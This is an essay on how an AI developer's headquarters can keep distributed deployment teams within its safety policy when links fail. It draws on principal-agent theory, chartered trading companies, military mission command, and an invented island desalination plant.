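# Enforcing central safety policies on distributed AI deployment teams when communication is unreliable

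## The control problem when messages are late or lost

Organisations with distant operations usually set their safety policy in one place and apply it in many others. Headquarters is the body that sets the policy and is accountable for it, such as a board, a ministry, a general staff or, in artificial intelligence (AI), often the company that developed the model. A field team is the people who apply the policy elsewhere. The control problem is how headquarters can keep field teams within its policy when it sees little of what they do and cannot rely on reaching them.

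In a constructed example, a desalination plant on an island uses an AI system to read its sensors and draft maintenance orders. The system has read-only access to the plant's control network, and under company policy the safety group at headquarters must approve every new permission. On Monday the satellite link fails, and the repair crew expects to restore it by Thursday or Friday. On Tuesday a chemical dosing pump begins to drift out of range. The only technician who can tune it by hand is on the mainland, and the island has about two days of water in storage. The AI system recommends a series of small corrections, which it could make itself if it had write access. The shift leader has the administrator password and could grant that access in a minute.

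If she refuses, the plant may have to shut down and the island may run out of water. If she agrees, a system that nobody has tested in this role will control the chemicals in the drinking water. On Monday, an hour after the link failed, headquarters sent a warning that the same version of the system had followed a faulty sensor at another plant and pushed a pump past its safe limit. She does not know about the warning because it is still in a queue, and headquarters does not know that a pump is drifting.

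The policy does not cover outages because its drafters assumed a working link. The shift leader therefore has discretion, meaning that she can make some choices without asking, although nobody decided to give it to her. Under delegation, headquarters would have granted her the right to decide, with or without limits fixed in advance.

### Who the field teams are

People who configure, run or test AI models away from headquarters are in the shift leader's position, but their working arrangements differ considerably. Some belong to business units of the same company. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) studies a multinational with more than 50 such units. They share a group-wide AI charter but keep their own data infrastructure, development pipelines and authority over what they deploy.

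Others are engineers whom an AI developer places with its customers. The industry calls them forward-deployed engineers, a role made popular by the data-analytics firm Palantir, which looked for people willing to enter unfamiliar territory "with very little direction" (Albergotti, 2025, *The new hot job in AI*). In May 2026 OpenAI launched a majority-controlled subsidiary for this work, known internally as DeployCo. Its engineers connect OpenAI's models to a client's data, tools and control mechanisms, so they strongly influence what a model can access (The Decoder, *OpenAI's DeployCo subsidiary adopts Palantir's playbook*). Anthropic announced a similar venture. Using LinkedIn data and recent acquisitions, Barron's estimated that the two developers together had 800 of these engineers in mid-November 2026, most of them hired within the previous year (cited in Mint, *Anthropic and OpenAI race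 to embed engineers*). The estimate is rough because neither company publishes a figure.

Resellers and consultancies add another layer between the developer and the user. OpenAI has expanded partnerships with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini to speed up corporate adoption, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are doubling down on enterprise AI*. These firms may configure a model for a client whom the developer's safety staff never meet. Field teams also include contractors who test a developer's models and staff at disconnected or classified sites, which deliberately have no outside link.

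The legal relationship between headquarters and the field team matters as much as the distance. Within one organisation, superiors can hire, reassign, promote and dismiss people, and raise or cut a field office's budget. Van Meter and Van Horn (1975), in *The Policy Implementation Process*, observe that many of these powers disappear when a policy passes from one organisation to another. The first organisation is then left mostly with advice, inducements and the threat to withdraw support. The US federal government could withhold grants from states that ignored its conditions, but it rarely did so, because the state agency was often its only ally in the area. An AI developer can likewise cut off a reseller, but it would lose the revenue and whatever view it had of the reseller's clients.

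### The principal-agent problem

Economists and political scientists describe this relation as a principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to do something it wants done. The agent has its own interests and knows things about the work that the principal cannot see, or can see only with effort or expense. Most of the difficulty goes away if the agent wants exactly what the principal wants, because it then needs little watching, or if the principal can see every action and so reward the right ones. When the agent has both its own interests and hidden knowledge, the principal cannot tell whether a bad result came from carelessness or bad luck.

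At the island plant, the shift leader and headquarters have legitimate interests that favour different decisions. The shift leader will have to face her neighbours if the taps run dry, and her bonus may depend on keeping the plant running. Headquarters will have to answer to regulators and to its other sites if the AI system contaminates the water.

Headquarters and the shift leader each know something the other doesn't. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, published an argument that senior leaders should override subordinates only when their "broader field of vision" gives them an insight that people lower down lack. The warning about the faulty sensor meets that standard. But the shift leader knows more about the condition of the pump, so headquarters would have no good reason to overrule her on that.

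Classical accounts of bureaucracy assume that subordinates faithfully carry out their superiors' decisions. Van Meter and Van Horn contrast this with the sociologist David Mechanic's 1962 argument that people low in a hierarchy gain real power when they control information, equipment or access to other people. They also describe a proposal by the political scientist Lawrence Baum to start from the opposite assumption, that subordinates alone determine what a policy becomes in practice, and then look for the forces that hold them back. Baum conceded that this assumption is not empirically defensible. But it is nearly accurate for a site in the middle of an outage, so it is useful to ask what still constrains a shift leader when nobody can reach her.

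### Four ways a message can fail

A late message arrives after the decision had to be made. The lag is the time between an event in the field and the arrival of headquarters' answer, and whether it is too long depends on how fast events move. A lag of four days would hardly matter for a decision about next year's spare parts, but it is too long for the pump. A late answer can also do harm because it responds to conditions that no longer exist. If headquarters learned on Friday about Tuesday's fault and ordered a shutdown, it might stop a plant that the team had already repaired.

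When messages can be lost, a shift leader who sends headquarters a question and hears nothing cannot tell whether the question was lost, headquarters is still deliberating, or the answer was lost. Confirmations help only in part, because they travel over the same link and can also be lost. Unless the two sides have agreed beforehand what silence means, each will interpret it in its own way, and a team under pressure is likely to choose the interpretation that is convenient for it.

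Instructions can be distorted even when the communication link works. Van Meter and Van Horn note that people who pass instructions within or between organisations inevitably alter them, sometimes on purpose. Their best example is Title I of the US Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965, which provided money for disadvantaged children. Many state and local officials had expected the law to fund schools in general. A widely circulated document then listed the programmes that the law supposedly permitted but left out many important requirements, including the one that aid should go to the disadvantaged. According to a federal programme officer, at least one state defined disadvantaged pupils as those who lacked skills in art, music and physical education. It tested its pupils, found that nearly all of them qualified, and spent the money on those subjects.

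Secrecy rules can block a message even when the link works. Staff at a classified site may not be allowed to tell an AI developer what they asked its model to do, and the developer's safety staff may lack the clearance to read the logs. A commercial client can impose milder restrictions through a confidentiality clause. Developers can also withhold information, for example by keeping the details of a model's weakness from outside contractors who would need them to test safely. Engineers can repair a broken link, but a secrecy rule stays in force until someone with authority changes it, so headquarters has to plan for never learning certain facts.

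### Why field teams depart from policy

A completely loyal field team can still break the rules, so diverging interests do not fully explain non-compliance. In *Administrative Feedback* (1973), a book on how superiors monitor subordinates, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman gave three reasons for non-compliance: subordinates may not know what their superiors want, may be unable to do it, or may not want to do it. Van Meter and Van Horn adopt these reasons as a summary of their own model. *The Control Function of Management*, a 1982 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives much the same explanation, saying that organisations need controls because people are sometimes "unable or unwilling" to act in the organisation's interest and sometimes do not understand what it expects of them.

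When noncompliance comes from ignorance, the remedy is a clearer instruction. In the Title I case, Congress clarified its intent in later versions of the law, and the Office of Education rewrote its regulations to require that programmes improve basic skills such as reading and mathematics. Once it had this definition, the state that had tested its pupils in art and music changed its criteria to comply.

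Better wording does not help a team that has too little training, money, information or time to comply. Van Meter and Van Horn cite a plan of the Johnson administration to build new communities on federal land inside American cities. Federal officials found that the law prevented them from selling the land cheaply, and the plan also depended on local officials with limited ability to act. Kaufman observes that a subordinate who faces impossible demands "will fashion his own policies to handle the situation", and that these often differ from what his leaders want. A rule that headquarters must approve every new permission becomes an impossible demand when the link goes down and the team must act. The remedy is to supply what the team lacks, such as a second technician or a backup radio, or to change the demand.

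When subordinates are unwilling to comply, the remedies are incentives, persuasion or different people. In the political scientist Graham Allison's account of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy understood President Kennedy's order to draw its blockade closer to Cuba but resisted it, and the president had to let one or several Soviet ships through. Van Meter and Van Horn also use Samuel Krislov's work on the courts. Krislov argued that compliance is greatest when it brings personal advantage, when penalties for opposition are certain and severe, and when subordinates accept the authority as legitimate. He singled out erratic enforcement as especially damaging. A headquarters with poor communications will tend to enforce its policies erratically, catching some violations and missing others more or less at random.

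People often disagree about why an organisation has failed. In 1971 a council advising President Nixon blamed the failings of US regulatory agencies on their organisation and structure. The economist Roger Noll replied that the regulators had chosen to pursue aims contrary to the public interest, which implied that restructuring the agencies would change little. Headquarters would face a similar question if it found on Friday that the AI system at the island plant had write access. The access log would look the same whether the shift leader thought the rule covered only permanent permissions, saw no other way to keep the water running, or regarded the rule as a nuisance. Dismissal would be a poor response to the first two, and a clearer memo would not help with the third.

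### Controls before, at and after the decision

Much management advice describes control as a cycle of setting a standard, measuring performance against it and correcting deviations. According to the MIT Sloan Management Review article, this picture can mislead because measurement and feedback are not feasible in many circumstances. A broken communication link is one such circumstance, but some controls still work without the link, and sorting controls by when they act shows which ones.

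| Control | When it acts | What must cross the link | During an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and training | Before the decision | Nothing, once the team is in place | Continues to work |
| Written rules | Before | Amendments | The last version received stays in force |
| Approval by headquarters | At the decision | A question and an answer, in time | Stops working |
| Technical lock, key at headquarters | At | A release code | Stays shut |
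| Technical lock, key on site | At | Nothing | Depends on whoever holds the key |
| Reports and remote monitoring | After the decision | Records of what happened | Headquarters sees nothing until the link returns |
| Audits and inspections | After | Nothing, if an inspector travels to the site | Can wait, if the records survive |
| Rewards and sanctions | After | Findings about conduct | Deter only if the team expects the findings to get out |

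Selection, training and rules are in place before an outage, so it hardly affects them, but they do go out of date. The shift leader's training could not include a fault that another plant discovered on Monday. Headquarters may respond by writing longer and more exact rules. However, in a study of federal grants that Van Meter and Van Horn quote, Martha Derthick warned that specific requirements leave less room to adapt to local peculiarities. Van Meter and Van Horn add that officials under strict rules may work to satisfy the requirements and lose sight of their purpose.

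Approval depends on communication more than any other control, because both the question and the answer must arrive before the decision is due. A technical lock, meaning hardware or software that blocks an action until someone supplies a key, can work without a communication link. Its designers must choose whether the lock stops the action when a required check is impossible (failing closed) or lets it proceed (failing open). The password at the island plant restrains the AI system but not the shift leader, who knows it. If only headquarters had held the password, she could not have used it by mistake, but she also could not have used it to save the water supply.

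Controls that act after a decision can tolerate some delay, because part of their effect comes from people anticipating them. Van Meter and Van Horn describe regular audits, together with the known power to withhold funds, as strong deterrents even when nobody uses that power. If a shift leader knows that a complete log will reach headquarters on Friday, that knowledge already has some influence on decisions made on Tuesday. This works only if the records survive the outage, the field team cannot edit them, and somebody reads them. Kaufman found that feedback systems were often inadequate and that superiors often did not want to know what was going on in the field. Audits also cannot undo some harms, such as those to people who have already drunk chemically contaminated water, so where the harm is irreversible, headquarters has to rely mainly on the earlier controls.

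Most of the evidence on how these controls perform comes from outside AI. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues found "limited empirical work" on how frameworks for responsible AI perform in complex, globally distributed organisations, and their study used interviews and documents, without access to code or system-level data. Older institutions are much better documented. Kaufman followed five US Forest Service rangers for an earlier book, which Talking About Organizations' *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector* summarises. The rangers worked far from their superiors, but the agency stayed unified.

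Evidence of this kind is most relevant to how people behave when their superiors cannot reach them, and less relevant to how much can go wrong during an outage. A ranger out of contact for three days could make only a limited number of decisions, whereas an AI system with write access might change thousands of settings before communication was restored. Software can also log every change and block any outside a fixed range, which a paper manual could not do with a ranger's decisions.

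## The Hudson's Bay and East India Companies: control by contract and letter

Chartered trading companies ran posts across oceans for generations with no faster link than a sailing ship, and many of their letters, contracts and logs survive. The East India Company received its royal charter in 1600 and the Hudson's Bay Company in 1670. Each had a monopoly on English trade with its region and directed that trade from London. Employees who traded for the company also had the opportunity to trade for themselves, which contemporaries called private trade. The Hudson's Bay Company forbade it and tried to detect it, while the East India Company came to allow much of it and used it as part of its employees' pay.

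### How long an answer took

The first two ships left for Hudson Bay in 1668 and returned the next year, according to a University of Oxford case study. Supply ships later carried letters on a yearly trip, so a question asked one year was answered the next. *Covenant Servants* (Stephen, 2009) gives the example of George Geyer, governor of the post at Port Nelson, who asked in 1687 for permission to come home. The company's directors, known as the London Committee, refused in 1688. They put him off again in 1690 and 1691 because England was at war with France.

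In some years the ship did not complete its voyage. In 1705 the vessel due to leave the post at Albany could not get out of the bay and had to winter on an island, so nobody went home. In 1682 the Committee suspected Thomas Phipps, a warehouse keeper, of links with a rival trading expedition and wrote to order him home, but the ship carrying the letter never arrived. Phipps stayed at his post, returning employees spoke well of him in London, and by 1685 the Committee had put him in command of Port Nelson. The loss of the letter may have saved an innocent man's job, but it could as easily have left a guilty man in charge of the warehouse.

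News from London also went out of date. In 1764 William Richards, the surgeon at Albany, asked to renew his contract at £48 a year. He did not know that the Seven Years' War had ended and that peace had lowered wages. The Committee refused and hired another surgeon at £36.

Letters to Asia took longer. According to Erikson and Bearman (2006), *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, the East India Company's posts were often six to eight months from London. The *Prince Augustus*, for example, left England on 25 November 1722 and reached Mokha, on the Red Sea, on 3 June 1723. At that distance, a question and its answer spent at least a year at sea, and ships also had to wait for the right season to round the Cape of Good Hope. The company averaged about 20 voyages a year over its trading life, so it could send letters more often than the Hudson's Bay Company, but years could still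 pass between a report of misconduct and any punishment.

### Contracts, pay and the household

Carlos and Nicholas (1990), in *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies*, dispute historians' earlier argument that lags of this length left chartered companies unable to control their managers. They argue that the Hudson's Bay Company understood the problem and addressed it with employment contracts, control systems and a social structure that suited its aims. Stephen's material shows how several of these controls worked and how the men bargained within them.

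The earliest surviving contracts date from 1776. In one, John Agnew, a surgeon aged about 19, agreed to serve for three years at £40 a year. He promised to obey the governor, not to trade on his own account, and to report anyone who did. If he broke any term, he would lose all the wages the company owed him and have to pay a £80 penalty and any damages the company suffered. Economists call money that an employee stands to lose for breaking a contract a bond. The wages were the more practical part of the bond because the company already held them, whereas it would have had to pursue Agnew for the £80.

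Employees also swore an oath. At York Fort on Christmas Eve 1718, each man swore to avoid private trade and to tell the governor who engaged in it and what goods were involved. The promise to inform on others was more useful to a distant headquarters than the promise to behave, because the men lived in cramped quarters and could see much of what their colleagues did.

Contracts ran for three or four years in the late seventeenth century and usually for five after 1713. Long terms saved on passages and kept experienced men in place. They also held down wages, since a man could bargain for more only when his contract expired. But the men had some power at that moment, because they could count the new arrivals on the yearly ship and work out how badly the governor needed them. At Albany in 1705, the company had sent few replacements, and none of the 18 men who signed on again accepted less than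 £24 a year, more than twice most labourers' starting wage.

Governors sometimes lacked the papers they needed to contest their men's claims. London kept the contracts that men had signed in Britain, so John Nixon, who was in charge at Albany in 1682, could not tell whose term had ended. He complained that "the men doe pretend their tymes are out".

The company also offered the prospect of later rewards. In 1722 John Wateridge, a mariner, agreed to stay at his old wage of £18 and trust to the Committee's generosity, and in 1725 it made him gunner at £24. Geyer received gratuities of £100 in each of the years 1690, 1691 and 1692, while the man in charge of the smaller post at New Severn earned £50 a year in 1690, according to a note in *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies*. A deferred reward works much like a bond, except that the employee stands to lose something he hopes for and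 has not yet earned. It depends on his belief that headquarters will remember him, and the Committee repeated that assurance in its letters year after year.

Recruitment and daily life supported the contracts. The company came to hire many of its men in the Orkney Islands, north of Scotland. War with France had made this attractive, since the navy's press gangs were taking men in London and the northern route was safer than the Channel. Carlos and Nicholas add that recruiting Orcadians may have eased tensions in the small, crowded posts. Each post was organised as a household, with the governor as master and the men as servants. They owed him obedience, and the company owed them food and lodging. Stephen shows that the men accepted this order and also used it to bargain. In 1703 the governor of Albany could keep some of his men only by promising each an extra five pounds of flour or meal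 a week.

### Checking one record against another

The Committee in London had several records of the same trade from different people. It knew what goods it had shipped out, and the factor, the merchant in charge of a post, sent home accounts. The furs arrived in London for auction, and returning employees could tell the Committee what they had seen. The company also issued a standard of trade, which listed the price of each article in beaver skins.

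For example, suppose London ships 100 guns to a post, the standard price is ten skins a gun, and the factor reports 20 guns left at the end of the year. The other 80 should have brought in 800 skins. If the ship unloads only 700, the factor has to explain the missing 100, perhaps by showing that he gave ten guns away as presents. He cannot easily lie about the number of guns left, because his successor will count them.

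This check set only a minimum, which a skilled trader could exceed. If he got 12 skins for each gun, the post would take in 960, while London would expect only 800. The company called the surplus the overplus and recorded it in the factory accounts. But a factor could report only part of his overplus and keep the rest without leaving a gap in the books. London could catch him only through a witness or by searching the ship that carried his furs home.

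After the French captured the company's posts on James Bay in 1686, men returning from Port Nelson accused Geyer of hiding a large quantity of beaver to send home for his own profit. The Committee told him it had heard the complaints and "overlook't all", and gave him a new three-year contract. It could hardly do without him during the war. Stephen connects this with the advice of an early eighteenth-century moralist, William Fleetwood, who recommended hinting to a valued servant that his dishonesty was known, because mild suspicion might make him work harder and public disgrace would ruin him.

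That may have been good advice for managing Geyer, but it was riskier as a policy for the whole post. The men had sworn to report private trade and could now see that reporting it had no consequences for the governor. Witnesses also had their own motives. Governors feared that men who went home with a grudge would tell malicious stories to any Committee member who would listen, and the year's lag in communication meant the governors could not answer in time.

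Carlos and Nicholas treated accounting as only one of the company's many techniques. *Transaction cost economics and nineteenth century fur trade accounting* (1996) extends their work to original documents from 1821 to 1860, when slow communication still caused the company uncertainty.

### Whether the company was in control

In *Managing the Manager*, Carlos and Nicholas (1993) built a mathematical model of the relation between the Hudson's Bay Company and its managers. They simulated the model and calibrated it with data from the company's records, choosing values for the quantities they could not observe so that the model reproduced the figures they could. Their estimates indicated that managers' self-interest was a potential problem for chartered companies, but that the Hudson's Bay Company had its managers under control.

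A manager who traded privately without being caught would have left no record of it in the accounts, so the estimate of his behaviour rests on the model's assumptions about what a self-interested manager would do. The calibration is therefore better evidence that the company's terms of employment made honesty worthwhile than that its managers were honest.

Carlos and Nicholas had made the broader claim that a company which kept buying, shipping and selling under one management had lower costs than individual merchants would have had. Jones and Ville (1996), in *Efficient Transactors or Rent-Seeking Monopolists?*, argued that no specific evidence supported this. They also found "abundant evidence of persistent opportunism" in the histories of several companies, including the Hudson's Bay Company, and judged the attempts to stop it largely unsuccessful. Carlos and Nicholas (1996) replied in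 *Theory and history*, published in the same volume of the *Journal of Economic History*, with sources that ranged from the archives of the Hudson's Bay and Royal African companies to the economic theory of multinational firms. Jones and Ville then added a two-page rejoinder.

Whether the Hudson's Bay Company's managers obeyed London is a separate question from whether the company made money or was an efficient way to trade. The company's long life doesn't settle whether it was obeyed or efficient, because a monopoly can survive weak control when its customers have few other suppliers. Erikson and Bearman report that oaths and bonds failed at the East India Company and later at the Hudson's Bay Company too. If the Hudson's Bay Company did keep its managers in hand, it was probably because of its other controls. Geyer's case fits parts of both accounts, since he seems to have traded for himself,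 and London found out, kept him, and got its furs.

The Hudson's Bay Company also had an advantage that others could not gain by copying its methods. Furs were worth most in Europe, and few ships left the bay, so stolen goods had few routes to market. The Royal African Company, chartered two years later, had serious trouble with its agents, who were hard to monitor and had ample chances to trade for themselves.

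### Private trade as pay in the East India Company

Asian ports offered even more such chances, since an East India Company employee could buy cotton in one port and sell it in the next without sending anything to England. The company tried oaths and bonds in its early decades. Edward Barlow, first mate of the *Delight* in 1682, recalled an oath against dealing in the company's goods, backed by a bond of £500 or more. He wrote "let their own consciences be the judge" of whether people had kept it.

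Ruef (2015), reviewing a later book by Erikson in *Review of Between Monopoly and Free Trade*, dates the company's change of approach to the 1660s, when it increasingly recognised that it could not limit private trade. It gradually withdrew from the country trade (trade between Asian ports) between 1667 and 1679, and left that trade to individuals from 1680. It kept its claim to a monopoly on much of the trade between Asia and Britain.

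Money was a large part of the reason. The company had less capital than its Dutch rival, so it leased ships instead of owning them, gave up monitoring its employees, and let them earn money for themselves so that it could pay them less. It also had to find people willing to go, even though salaries were low and between 15 and 20 per cent of its men died in each sailing season.

This arrangement made dismissal a serious threat, because a dismissed man lost both his salary and the position that had made his own trade possible. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, describes employees who traded for the company and for themselves at the same time, using company resources for their private business. She concludes that private trade and dismissal together made the contracts work, and that salaries and bonds served little purpose.

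An invented example shows the difference. A factor earns £40 a year in salary and £400 from private trade, and expects to stay ten more years. He could defraud the company of £300, with a one-in-four chance that London would find out. If it did, its dismissal letter would take two years to reach him, so he would lose eight years of income.

| What he could lose | Amount at stake | Expected loss at one chance in four |
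|---|---|---|
| Salary only | 8 × £40 = £320 | £80 |
| Salary and a £500 bond | £320 + £500 = £820 | £205 |
| Salary and private trade | 8 × £440 = £3,520 | £880 |

The fraud is profitable if the factor stands to lose only a salary or a bond, but not if he stands to lose his private trade. That threat would weaken if the letter took six years instead of two, because his expected loss would fall by half, to £440. If he planned to retire within two years, his expected loss would be zero, because he would be gone before the letter came.

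Dismissal, the company's strongest sanction, worked well on the merchants it employed but poorly on the captains who carried its goods. The company leased its ships, and their owners had the right to sell the post of captain, which a buyer could pass on or leave to his heirs. This weakness lasted until the 1780s, when the company's directors in London gained full control of the market in these posts.

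The Dutch East India Company tried to supervise its employees more closely. It barred them from the country trade (trade between Asian ports) and set up a single Asian headquarters at Batavia, now Jakarta. The headquarters shortened the communication lag, but its officials became difficult to control themselves. According to Erikson and Bearman, they siphoned off profits, concentrated on existing income, and failed to pursue direct trade with China.

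*Agents with Principles* (Wezel and Ruef, 2017) uses nearly a century of personnel records for more than half a million ordinary Dutch East India Company seafarers. Monitoring reduced desertion when the company treated private trade as subordinate to its chain of command, but social bonds did more to prevent desertion when it placed private trade above the chain of command. A licence to trade therefore changes which other controls work.

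### Captains who stayed too long

Under the English licence, captains and crew had space in the hold for their own goods between Asian ports, which gave them a reason to delay the voyage home. The company expected a ship to spend six months in the East, but some captains dawdled from port to port until they had missed the season for sailing home around the Cape, then traded for another year at the company's expense.

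Erikson and Bearman reconstructed this trade from records of 4,572 voyages between 1601 and 1833. Captains did not record private trading in the company's books, so they inferred it from routes. They counted a voyage as private trade if the ship stayed in the East longer than the average for its season and returned to a port it had already visited. They excluded simple shuttles between two ports, because the company sometimes hired out ships for those. Of 1,070 voyages between 1680 and 1764, 288 (27 per cent) met this test.

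As a check, they looked at the captains' experience. A private trader had to deal with local officials and customs without the company's help, so he was expected to know the region well. Captains who had already visited at least four of the regions on their route made 41 voyages, 27 of which counted as private trade. Captains with no such experience made 303 voyages, 79 of which counted as private trade. The pattern supports the test, although some of those 79 voyages were probably made by inexperienced captains who were merely late.

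Erikson and Bearman then drew a network in which each port was a point and each trip between two ports was a line. The networks for 1712, 1720 and 1728 split in two when they removed the private-trade voyages. The networks stayed better connected when, for each private voyage, they instead removed another voyage to the same destination. A test with 2,200 simulated networks gave a similar result. Private traders were also twice as likely as other captains to find new ports. According to Erikson and Bearman, the connections gave the company better information on prices and more than one source of supply, and helped it overtake the Dutch.

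Part of this result follows from the study's definition of private trade. A long voyage that doubles back will usually contain more port-to-port trips than a quick one, so taking it out removes more lines. Matching by destination does not correct for that. The break between regions is harder to dismiss, because a captain could make many trips without leaving the Indian coast.

Ruef raises other doubts. Erikson estimates in her book that captains chose nearly half of their ports on information from other crews, and less than a fifth on formal orders. But company orders often named a whole region, and she treats them as naming its largest trading post, so she may have counted some obedient captains as independent. She also doesn't have the routes of rival companies for comparison, so it is hard to say how much the English company's captains contributed to its share price and trade volume, which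 were doing much better than those of the Dutch company by the 1720s and 1730s.

The directors, at least, did not plan it. They complained about delays for more than a century and paid bonuses to captains who came home on time. They had good reason, because the fees they owed shipowners for late vessels may have reached 36 per cent of profits in some seasons.

### Harms that no ledger recorded

Captain Henry Kent's career shows what a network of ports leaves out. In 1746 he landed at a port on or near Borneo that no other company ship had visited. In 1753, on his last voyage as captain of the *Dragon*, he stopped for months in Madagascar, where he traded guns, ammunition and alcohol for supplies and slaves. He took 74 people on board, put down a small revolt, and then took on 71 more from another ship. The company was not officially in the slave trade at the time. Kent sailed on to India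 and Sumatra, doubled back and missed his season, and nobody knows what became of the 145 captives.

Both voyages extended the company's network. Erikson and Bearman tell the story themselves, and their aim is to explain the structure of trade, not to judge its effects. But they also write that the captains' conduct produced a market with "benefits for all participants", and the people in the *Dragon*'s hold can't have been participants in that sense. People in India were harmed as well. When Adam Smith condemned the fraud and abuse in the company's affairs, he had in mind employees who extorted land taxes from the Indian countryside. According to a standard account of how British rule began, residents who traded privately and tried to avoid taxes drew the company, and then the British government, into local politics.

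The case for tolerating disobedience is therefore limited. People in the field sometimes see opportunities that headquarters has missed, and the company gained from some that its captains pursued against orders. It also paid for the captains' delays, so it could at least compare the cost with the gain. It did not weigh that gain against the harm to the captives, who had no way to complain to London.

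### What carries over to a safety policy

Most of these controls protected the company's own property and worked best when a breach left a gap in its books. A breach of safety policy may not show up there. If the shift leader at the island plant gives the AI system write access and nothing goes wrong, the plant keeps running and its accounts look better than if she had obeyed. Even if the water makes people ill, the loss may never appear in the company's figures. Headquarters can still compare records kept by different people, but those records must cover what the policy regulates: who changed a permission, what the system then did, and what an independent sample of the water contained.

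The penalties have the same bias. Agnew's contract made him liable for damage to the company but did not mention damage to anyone else. If a modern contract with a reseller or contractor follows that pattern, the penalty a field team faces for a breach will have little to do with the harm the breach causes. Deferred rewards can make matters worse. If the shift leader's bonus depends on keeping the plant running, a second bonus for a clean safety record may only give her a reason to hide a breach.

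Dismissal still has some force, because it can punish any breach that comes to light, whoever was harmed. How much it deters depends on how much better the job is than the next one available. An engineer whom a competitor would hire within a week has little to lose, but a consultancy that depends on one developer's models could lose a great deal. Dismissal can only deter, and the factor in the invented example would have stayed at his post for two more years after the fraud. That delay matters little if the harm is a missing bale of cotton, but it matters a great deal if someone is still running an unsafe system.

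The East India Company's bargain, freedom in one area for obedience in another, is safest when headquarters bears any losses from that freedom. A developer could let field teams choose their own tools, schedules and working methods on those terms, and accept some waste. It has no right to offer them the same freedom over risks to a client's customers or to people who drink the water. The captains also kept their private trade out of the company's books, so the directors could not easily learn from the useful parts of it. If field teams are allowed to try new methods openly and log the results, headquarters has a chance to adopt the good ideas and stop the dangerous ones.

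## Armies: orders that state their purpose, and the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

The trading companies influenced distant employees mainly through incentives. Armies have focused more on the orders themselves, because a battle may change in the hours an order takes to arrive. Many now teach mission command, in which commanders state the purpose and limits of an action and let subordinates choose the method.

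### From Jena to the US Army's manual

After Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, reformers such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau looked for better ways to command large armies over long distances. According to the U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019), they realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Prussian officers debated how to apply this idea for decades and tested it in wars against Denmark, Austria and France. The German drill regulations adopted the resulting method in 1888 under the name *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics".

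Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, did much to spread the use of orders that state their purpose. He thought commanders could not rely on any plan beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so they should issue only essential orders and leave tactical details to subordinates. He called the supposed advantage of constant intervention "largely illusory" and thought a commander who kept intervening would spoil other people's work and take on more than he could finish.

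Under the US Army's field regulations of 1905, if an order would take a long time to arrive and the situation might change in the meantime, its writer should avoid detailed instructions, stress the objective and leave open how to achieve it.

The 2019 manual goes further and requires subordinates to use their initiative when their orders no longer fit the situation. If there is time, they should first tell their commander what has changed and what they propose to do. If they cannot reach the commander, or an opportunity is about to pass, they must depart from the orders. When unsure whether to ask or act, they should act, provided they stay within the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the result the commander wants.

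Under the manual, subordinates also treat a commander's silence as consent. As far as possible, they report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander specifically refuses. The island shift leader had no such convention. The drawback of this convention is that if a refusal is lost on the way, the subordinate goes ahead anyway.

The manual's example of initiative without contact is the invasion of Sicily in July 1943. High winds scattered 3,400 US paratroopers far from their landing zones. Small groups cut communication lines, set up roadblocks and attacked any enemy positions they found, and some German reports put their numbers at ten times the real figure. The situation suited mission command because almost any damage to the enemy helped, whoever did it and in whatever order. Initiative is riskier when one group's safety depends on what another group is doing.

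### Needing less information

In *Command in War* (1985), the military historian Martin van Creveld wrote that an organisation with too little information for its task has only two options. It can increase its capacity to process information, or it can redesign itself and the task so that it needs less information. If it does neither, it will perform worse. The US Marine Corps placed this passage at the start of *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter in its own manual.

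At the island plant, a backup radio would be a solution of the first kind. A bigger water tank would be a solution of the second kind, because with two weeks of stored water instead of two days, tuning the pump could wait until the link returned. Training a second person on the island to tune the pump by hand would also be a solution of the second kind.

Mission command also belongs to the second kind. A shift leader who understands a policy's purpose needs fewer instructions from headquarters, but she still needs facts, and no statement of purpose could have told her what was in the queued warning. The bigger tank would have given her time to receive both the warning and an answer.

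An organization can also choose to perform worse. An army that halts whenever its radios fail may lose the battle, but a company can sometimes accept the delay of stopping a machine until it hears from headquarters, and for some hazards it should.

### Grant's order to Sherman

The manual quotes a letter from the American Civil War that shows the parts of such an order. On 4 April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant, who commanded the Union armies, wrote to General William T. Sherman about the spring campaign. Grant's purpose was to make all parts of the army work together towards a common centre. Sherman's task was to break up Joseph E. Johnston's Confederate army, then push as far as he could into enemy country and damage its war resources.

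Grant set few limits. He asked for Sherman's plan as early as possible, and his own plan depended on the enemy staying quiet long enough for Grant to move first. He left the method to Sherman, who was free to do the work "in [his] own way".

Sherman replied on 10 April with a plan and his own account of what Grant wanted. He promised to ignore side issues and to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, Nathaniel Banks. The manual's extract from Grant's letter contains no such instruction, so Sherman seems to have worked it out from the purpose. His reply also let Grant check, before the campaign began, that they both understood the order the same way.

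In the extract, Grant sets no limit on harm to civilians beyond directing the damage at war resources. Today, whatever their commander's purpose, US Army soldiers must obey the law of war and the rules of engagement, which state when they may use force. Mission command therefore works within a set of fixed rules.

### An AI instruction in the same form

The company that owns the island plant could model its AI policy on Grant's order or write it as a list of rules. Both versions here are invented.

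| | Purpose-based version | Rule-by-rule version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The AI system finds faults early, so that the island has safe water without interruption. | None given |
| Task | Use the system to read the plant's sensors and draft maintenance orders. | The system reads the 40 sensors on the attached list. A certified technician signs every order it drafts. |
| Limits | The system never controls chemical dosing, whether or not the link is working. | The system has read-only access. The safety group approves every new permission in writing. |
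| What the team may change | Anything else that serves the purpose, including what the system can read or operate. Log each change and report it. | Nothing |
| During an outage | Tell headquarters what you intend to do if you can. If you can't, act within the limits. | Permissions stay as they are. If a dosing pump leaves its range, stop it. |

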